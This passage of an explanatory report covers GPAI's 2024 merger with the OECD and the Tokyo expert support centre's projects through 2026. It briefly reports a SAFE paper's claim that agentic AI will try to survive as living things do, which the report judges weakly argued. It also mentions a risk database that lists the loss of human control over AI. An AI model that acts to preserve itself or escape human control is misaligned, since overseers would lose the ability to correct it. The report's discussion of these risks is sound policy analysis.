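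Wyckoff's background gives him reason to favour the OECD, and he misdates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies by a year. But GPAI's rules support much of his argument. They restricted the experts to applied work but let them make practical recommendations, which could easily have caused the misunderstanding he describes. His judgement that GPAI produced few useful outputs is harder to assess, because he doesn't evaluate individual projects.

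Members had partial answers to these complaints. In Tokyo they presented the OECD's work on AI governance as a complement to GPAI's projects, and in their rules they invited the OECD into every working group to avoid duplication. The revised rules also let national institutes support individual projects, which could spread the work beyond Montreal and Paris. A Tokyo centre would spread it further but would not solve the problem of paying another country's institute.

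GPAI also had defenders outside government. An article published by CIRSD, a think tank in Serbia, described it as perhaps the international AI organisation with the strongest support from states. Wyckoff calls the near-doubling of membership in four years an impressive diplomatic achievement. This suggests that governments wanted to belong to GPAI, but it doesn't show that they used its reports.

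### The merger with the OECD in July 2024

In New Delhi in December 2023, the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but within seven months they had merged its work with the OECD's.

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. It offered the Executive Council two options: keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. The council chose the second option on 7 March. It approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement was due to expire on 30 June. India, as chair, announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

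The partnership initially included 44 countries and the European Union. Six of the countries did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members take part "on an equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD.

| | Before July 2024 | Under the merged partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Main decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
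| New members | Two-thirds majority of ministers | Consensus |
| Main working body | Executive Council of officials | Plenary of all members, at least twice a year |
| Steering body | Six governments and six experts; drew up the work plan | Some governments, experts and other interest groups; prepares proposals but takes no decisions |
| Experts | GPAI's own group, on three-year terms | One network combining GPAI's and the OECD's experts, with no time limit |
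| Reports | Experts wrote and approved them | OECD staff draft them with experts; the plenary approves them |
| Annual fee | EUR 54,000 | EUR 20,000 for countries outside the OECD; OECD members pay through its core budget |

The merger dealt with Wyckoff's complaints about funding and control by moving both to an established organisation. It also reduced the experts' independence. They can speak in the plenary but not vote, and a report on the official work programme needs governments' approval before it can carry GPAI's name. Experts may still run projects outside the programme under a related brand, after giving members three weeks to comment. These projects receive no money from the partnership's budget. The consensus rule gives every government a veto, which may make critical or politically awkward findings harder to publish.

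Japan kept a strong position because it sat on the steering bodies of both GPAI and the OECD's AI working party, which gave it a place on the temporary steering group for the rest of 2024. The Tokyo centre received its own seat, as did the centres in Montreal and Paris. Japan, Canada and France continue to fund their centres directly.

### GPAI in late 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Of the G20's 2019 members, only China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are now outside GPAI. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that they actively promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts. The expert community has more than 500 people.

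South Korea and Singapore chaired the latest council meeting, in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to the chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), members praised the merger for connecting research with policy. They were judging their own decision, and the summary includes no measure of results. Members' current priorities include tracking national policies and computing capacity, analysing AI agents, and improving the reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process.

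The United States is still a member of GPAI. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies (The White House, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the original model for GPAI, but neither GPAI nor the OECD. Trump said his review of other organisations was continuing. The OECD and NICT's *What is GPAI?*, which lists members as of April 2026, both still include the United States. How actively it takes part is less clear, because the summary of the February council meeting does not name the delegations that attended.

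## The Tokyo expert support centre since 2024

Japan's proposal for a third GPAI support centre came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI in 2023, which made it easy to link the two.

### From the Hiroshima AI Process to a centre in Tokyo

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They also called on their ministers to pursue joint projects with GPAI and other organisations. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers welcomed projects on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), including those of a "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center", according to MIC's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). GPAI's ministers did not approve the centre until 13 December, but every G7 country belonged to GPAI, and the G7 evidently expected the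 centre to be approved.

NICT opened the centre on 1 July 2024. According to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), the centre is meant to support research on putting the Hiroshima principles and code into practice, and to gather evidence for policy on generative AI. In practice it mostly gives GPAI's experts operational and administrative help. Neither announcement mentions Abe or the G20 AI Principles. Japan could propose the centre because it had joined GPAI under Abe, but its reasons for proposing it date from Kishida's government.

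Yuko Harayama, a former co-chair of GPAI's future of work group, became the centre's secretary general. She had been a deputy director for science, technology and industry at the OECD and a full-time member of the Japanese government's science and technology council. Her OECD experience became relevant when India announced GPAI's merger with the OECD within days of the centre's opening. In 2026 NICT began calling the centre the Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community.

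Neither NICT nor MIC appears to have published a separate budget or staff number for the centre. The nearest figure is a MIC budget line for international cooperation on data flows and related matters, which rose from 140 million yen in fiscal 2024 to 300 million in fiscal 2025. This line includes both the centre and work on internet governance, so it does not show the centre's share. NICT may also contribute money. NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026) reports that Harayama took four of the centre's staff to Brazil in May 2026, so the centre has at least five people.

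### The SAFE project

The centre's first task was SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI), a project in GPAI's work plan for 2024. NICT's *SAFE Project* lists three planned steps: identify the organisations working on AI safety and their solutions, assess how effective and feasible the solutions are, and present them to GPAI's members and partners.

Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, two GPAI experts who had argued for the project since late 2023, led it and set up three tracks. Martinez ran the tracks on the technical safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and on the governance of the data those models use. Hodes ran the third, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

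The centre invited about 400 OECD and GPAI experts to apply, and 18 joined. They first met in October 2024, held seven working group meetings and reported to a GPAI summit in Serbia in December. The project ended that month, but the experts kept editing their reports. The centre presented a summary in Paris in February 2025, and NICT announced the publication of both reports on 3 September.

#### The report on testing and data

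*Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the first two tracks, concentrating on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to study and test advanced models. Cortés and colleagues consider the joint British and American tests the best approach so far, but warn that these tests depend on developers' willingness to share their models.

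They give two examples from before January 2025. The two institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release for its biological, cyber and software abilities and for the strength of its safeguards. For OpenAI's o1, the institutes published results on the same abilities but not on the safeguards, and did not explain the omission. The authors fear that companies may eventually give access only to governments that can legally demand it, as the European Union can under its AI Act.

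They defend the non-binding approach that Japan has promoted abroad since 2016. They argue that Japanese companies follow official guidelines because these companies are used to taking direction from government and fear for their reputations. They cite no compliance figures and concede that Japan might turn guidelines into law if companies, especially foreign ones, ignored them.

The paper also argues that data governance should go beyond privacy and copyright, and that developers should be able to establish where their training data came from and whether it is intact and accurate.

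The foreword promises ten recommendations, but the report contains eight. The most practical concerns incident reporting. Reports should identify whether a failure came from people, data, the model and its software, or the computing environment, and should use engineering measures such as the average time between failures. Another asks the international network of safety institutes to coordinate its evaluations and its response to incidents firmly enough to survive political changes. The authors also ask governments to:

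- consider human rights and fairness together with safety
- treat human creativity as a human right
- enforce stricter rules on social media
- work towards technical standards.

A further recommendation, that safety should be the "pillar" of future society, proposes no specific action.

The boldest recommendation is that governments challenge companies to stop developing agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Part of the argument is weak because it relies on an analogy, that AI modelled on human intelligence will try to survive as living things do, and the paper reports no experiment to support this. An addendum of September 2025 makes the better case that when an agent causes harm, it may be unclear whether the designer, the data provider or the business using it is responsible, and that errors can spread between connected agents.

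#### The database of risks and solutions

*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes the database that came out of the AGI track. The database has about 80 articles on risks and on established or early-stage solutions. Articles on risks explain the causes and link to countermeasures, so readers can see which risks have none. The risks range from AI-assisted bioterrorism to the loss of human control over AI systems.

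The database is useful as an index, but the paper calls it "not exhaustive", so a risk without a solution may be one for which nobody has written the article yet. It also mainly lists solutions without comparing how well they work. The project therefore completed the first of its three planned steps but did little of the assessment that was to follow.

The Tokyo centre guided the mapping and helped pay for it, but others did most of the research. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai led the work, the French organisation CeSIA reviewed the literature, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, contributed funds. The Dubai school has since expanded the database under the name GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness) and hopes to add it to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, according to the OECD's *AI safety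 solutions mapping*.

#### What the missing approval means

Both reports open with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, because the experts had planned them before the merger. The reports therefore cannot be taken to show the views of Japan or any other government, and no member has to act on them. Publishing without members' approval was normal under GPAI's old rules, but members must approve official reports issued since the merger, so the SAFE reports do not have the same standing.

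As a result, Cortés and co-authors were also freer to write that the new American administration might condone unsafe AI "in the name of unbound capitalism", a statement the United States would hardly have agreed to.

### The Tokyo Innovation Workshop

The centre held its first international conference, the Tokyo Innovation Workshop, on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 44% of participants came from government agencies, and 41% came from Asia. The workshop was part of a series in which experts and officials draft ideas for GPAI projects. Montreal and Paris had hosted earlier workshops.

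Participants worked in 12 groups on four themes and produced five proposals. Two of them became projects in 2026, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

| Theme | Proposal | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the Global South | "Living labs" to collect, test and share good practice | New project |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | A consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and measure cultural safety | New project |
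| Compatibility of governance frameworks | A detailed map of what different frameworks require, including the Hiroshima code | No project announced |
| Compatibility of governance frameworks | Voluntary tools and contract terms for sharing data across borders | No project announced |
| Open-source AI | A review of existing safety and governance tools to find gaps | No project announced |

The living labs proposal has become a plan for an online platform where people can share and test examples of AI use. The language project is meant to develop datasets and models with communities and cultural experts. GPAI's 2026 work plan lists both as "GPAI-associated" projects, which are exploratory projects that the three centres run alongside the policy projects members agree on by consensus. The centres also have a project on sharing data for AI training, which is close to one of the other proposals,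 but the OECD does not say it came from the workshop.

In a survey after the event, 47% of respondents wanted future workshops to move between cities around the world, according to NICT's *GPAI Associated Project Updates*. The next workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May 2026, the first outside the centres' home cities. Participants built on the Tokyo discussions and worked on AI literacy, cooperation on governance, locally specific research and cultural diversity. Task forces are developing their ideas for possible inclusion in GPAI's 2027 work plan, which members are due to discuss at a plenary in December 2026.

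### What students found in Japanese workplaces

The student communities project predates both the centre and the Hiroshima AI Process. A Japanese team has led the project and its forerunner since 2021, and the centres in Tokyo, Paris and Montreal now run it together. The Tokyo centre contributes field research. In fiscal 2025 about 40 students, with four supervisors, interviewed more than 15 companies and other organisations about their use of AI. They presented the results on 18 March 2026, according to NICT's *2025年度 学生コミュニティプロジェクト活動報告会 実施報告* (2026).

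Most organisations used AI to assist staff and left final decisions to people. Publishers used it to suggest book titles and find typing errors, but were cautious about copyright. Nishijin silk weavers in Kyoto were using it to detect flaws and generate traditional patterns. Construction companies and local governments kept people responsible for safety-critical designs and administrative decisions. Across the sample, the security of an organisation's computer systems strongly affected how widely it could use AI.

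Two students reported on how AI had changed workloads. At a large IT company, it cut the time spent on summaries, minutes and emails by about 15–20%, though some employees used it better than others. In translation, software reduced the work by up to about 70%, but translators struggled to get adequate pay for correcting its output, especially in complex documents. Their livelihoods increasingly depended on finding clients who would pay fairly.

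These figures cannot support conclusions about Japan as a whole. The sample covers about ten kinds of organisation, so many of the figures rest on one or two interviews. NICT's summary does not explain how the students chose the organisations or measured the savings, which may be the interviewees' own estimates. An organisation also has good reason to assure visitors that people remain in charge. The interviews are more useful as a source of questions for a larger survey, such as whether translators' pay has fallen faster than their workload.

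Harayama said the project ultimately aimed to bring students' findings into GPAI's international discussions. In February 2026 the three centres and an Indian educational organisation held a workshop for students in New Delhi, and a similar student community then started in India.

### Agentic AI and other work in 2026

SAFE called for the development of agentic AI to stop, but the centre's main research since then concerns how organisations use it. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* identifies a need for more data on how different sectors adopt and use these systems, and the centre is collecting case studies to help provide it.

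The centre presented its plans to GPAI's experts in November 2025, and they suggested covering more regions and subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). In February 2026 Harayama told the GPAI council in New Delhi which companies the centre was selecting and what the study's scope would be. By the plenary of 9 to 11 June in Paris, she had results from interviews in several countries. Merve Hickok, an adviser to the centre and a co-author of the first SAFE report, presented the findings to the experts. NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026) omits the findings and the number of interviews, so readers cannot judge the study's quality from it.

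The centre also took part in an OECD workshop in Bangkok in March 2026, where officials from Southeast Asia discussed a toolkit for making AI policy. The centre introduced GPAI, and researchers from another part of NICT presented their work on multilingual speech translation, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026).

Little of this work deals directly with the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 worked with the OECD to create the most practical result of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary system through which AI developers report how they manage risks.

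### Evidence of influence on policy

The best evidence that GPAI has influenced a law comes from a project older than the Tokyo centre. In 2023, GPAI's social media experts argued that companies should have to make AI-generated content detectable. According to Cortés and colleagues, the experts' discussions with European officials led to additions to the EU's AI Act, including the Article 50(2) requirement that providers mark such content in a machine-readable form. Cortés's co-author Alistair Knott had worked on the original proposal, so this is partly the experts' own assessment. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, a month before the Tokyo centre opened.

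No comparable claim has been found for the Tokyo centre. Its clearest influence so far is on GPAI's agenda, through the two projects that began as workshop proposals. The agentic AI study has a more direct route to governments because the centre is conducting it with the OECD secretariat as a full GPAI project, not an associated one.
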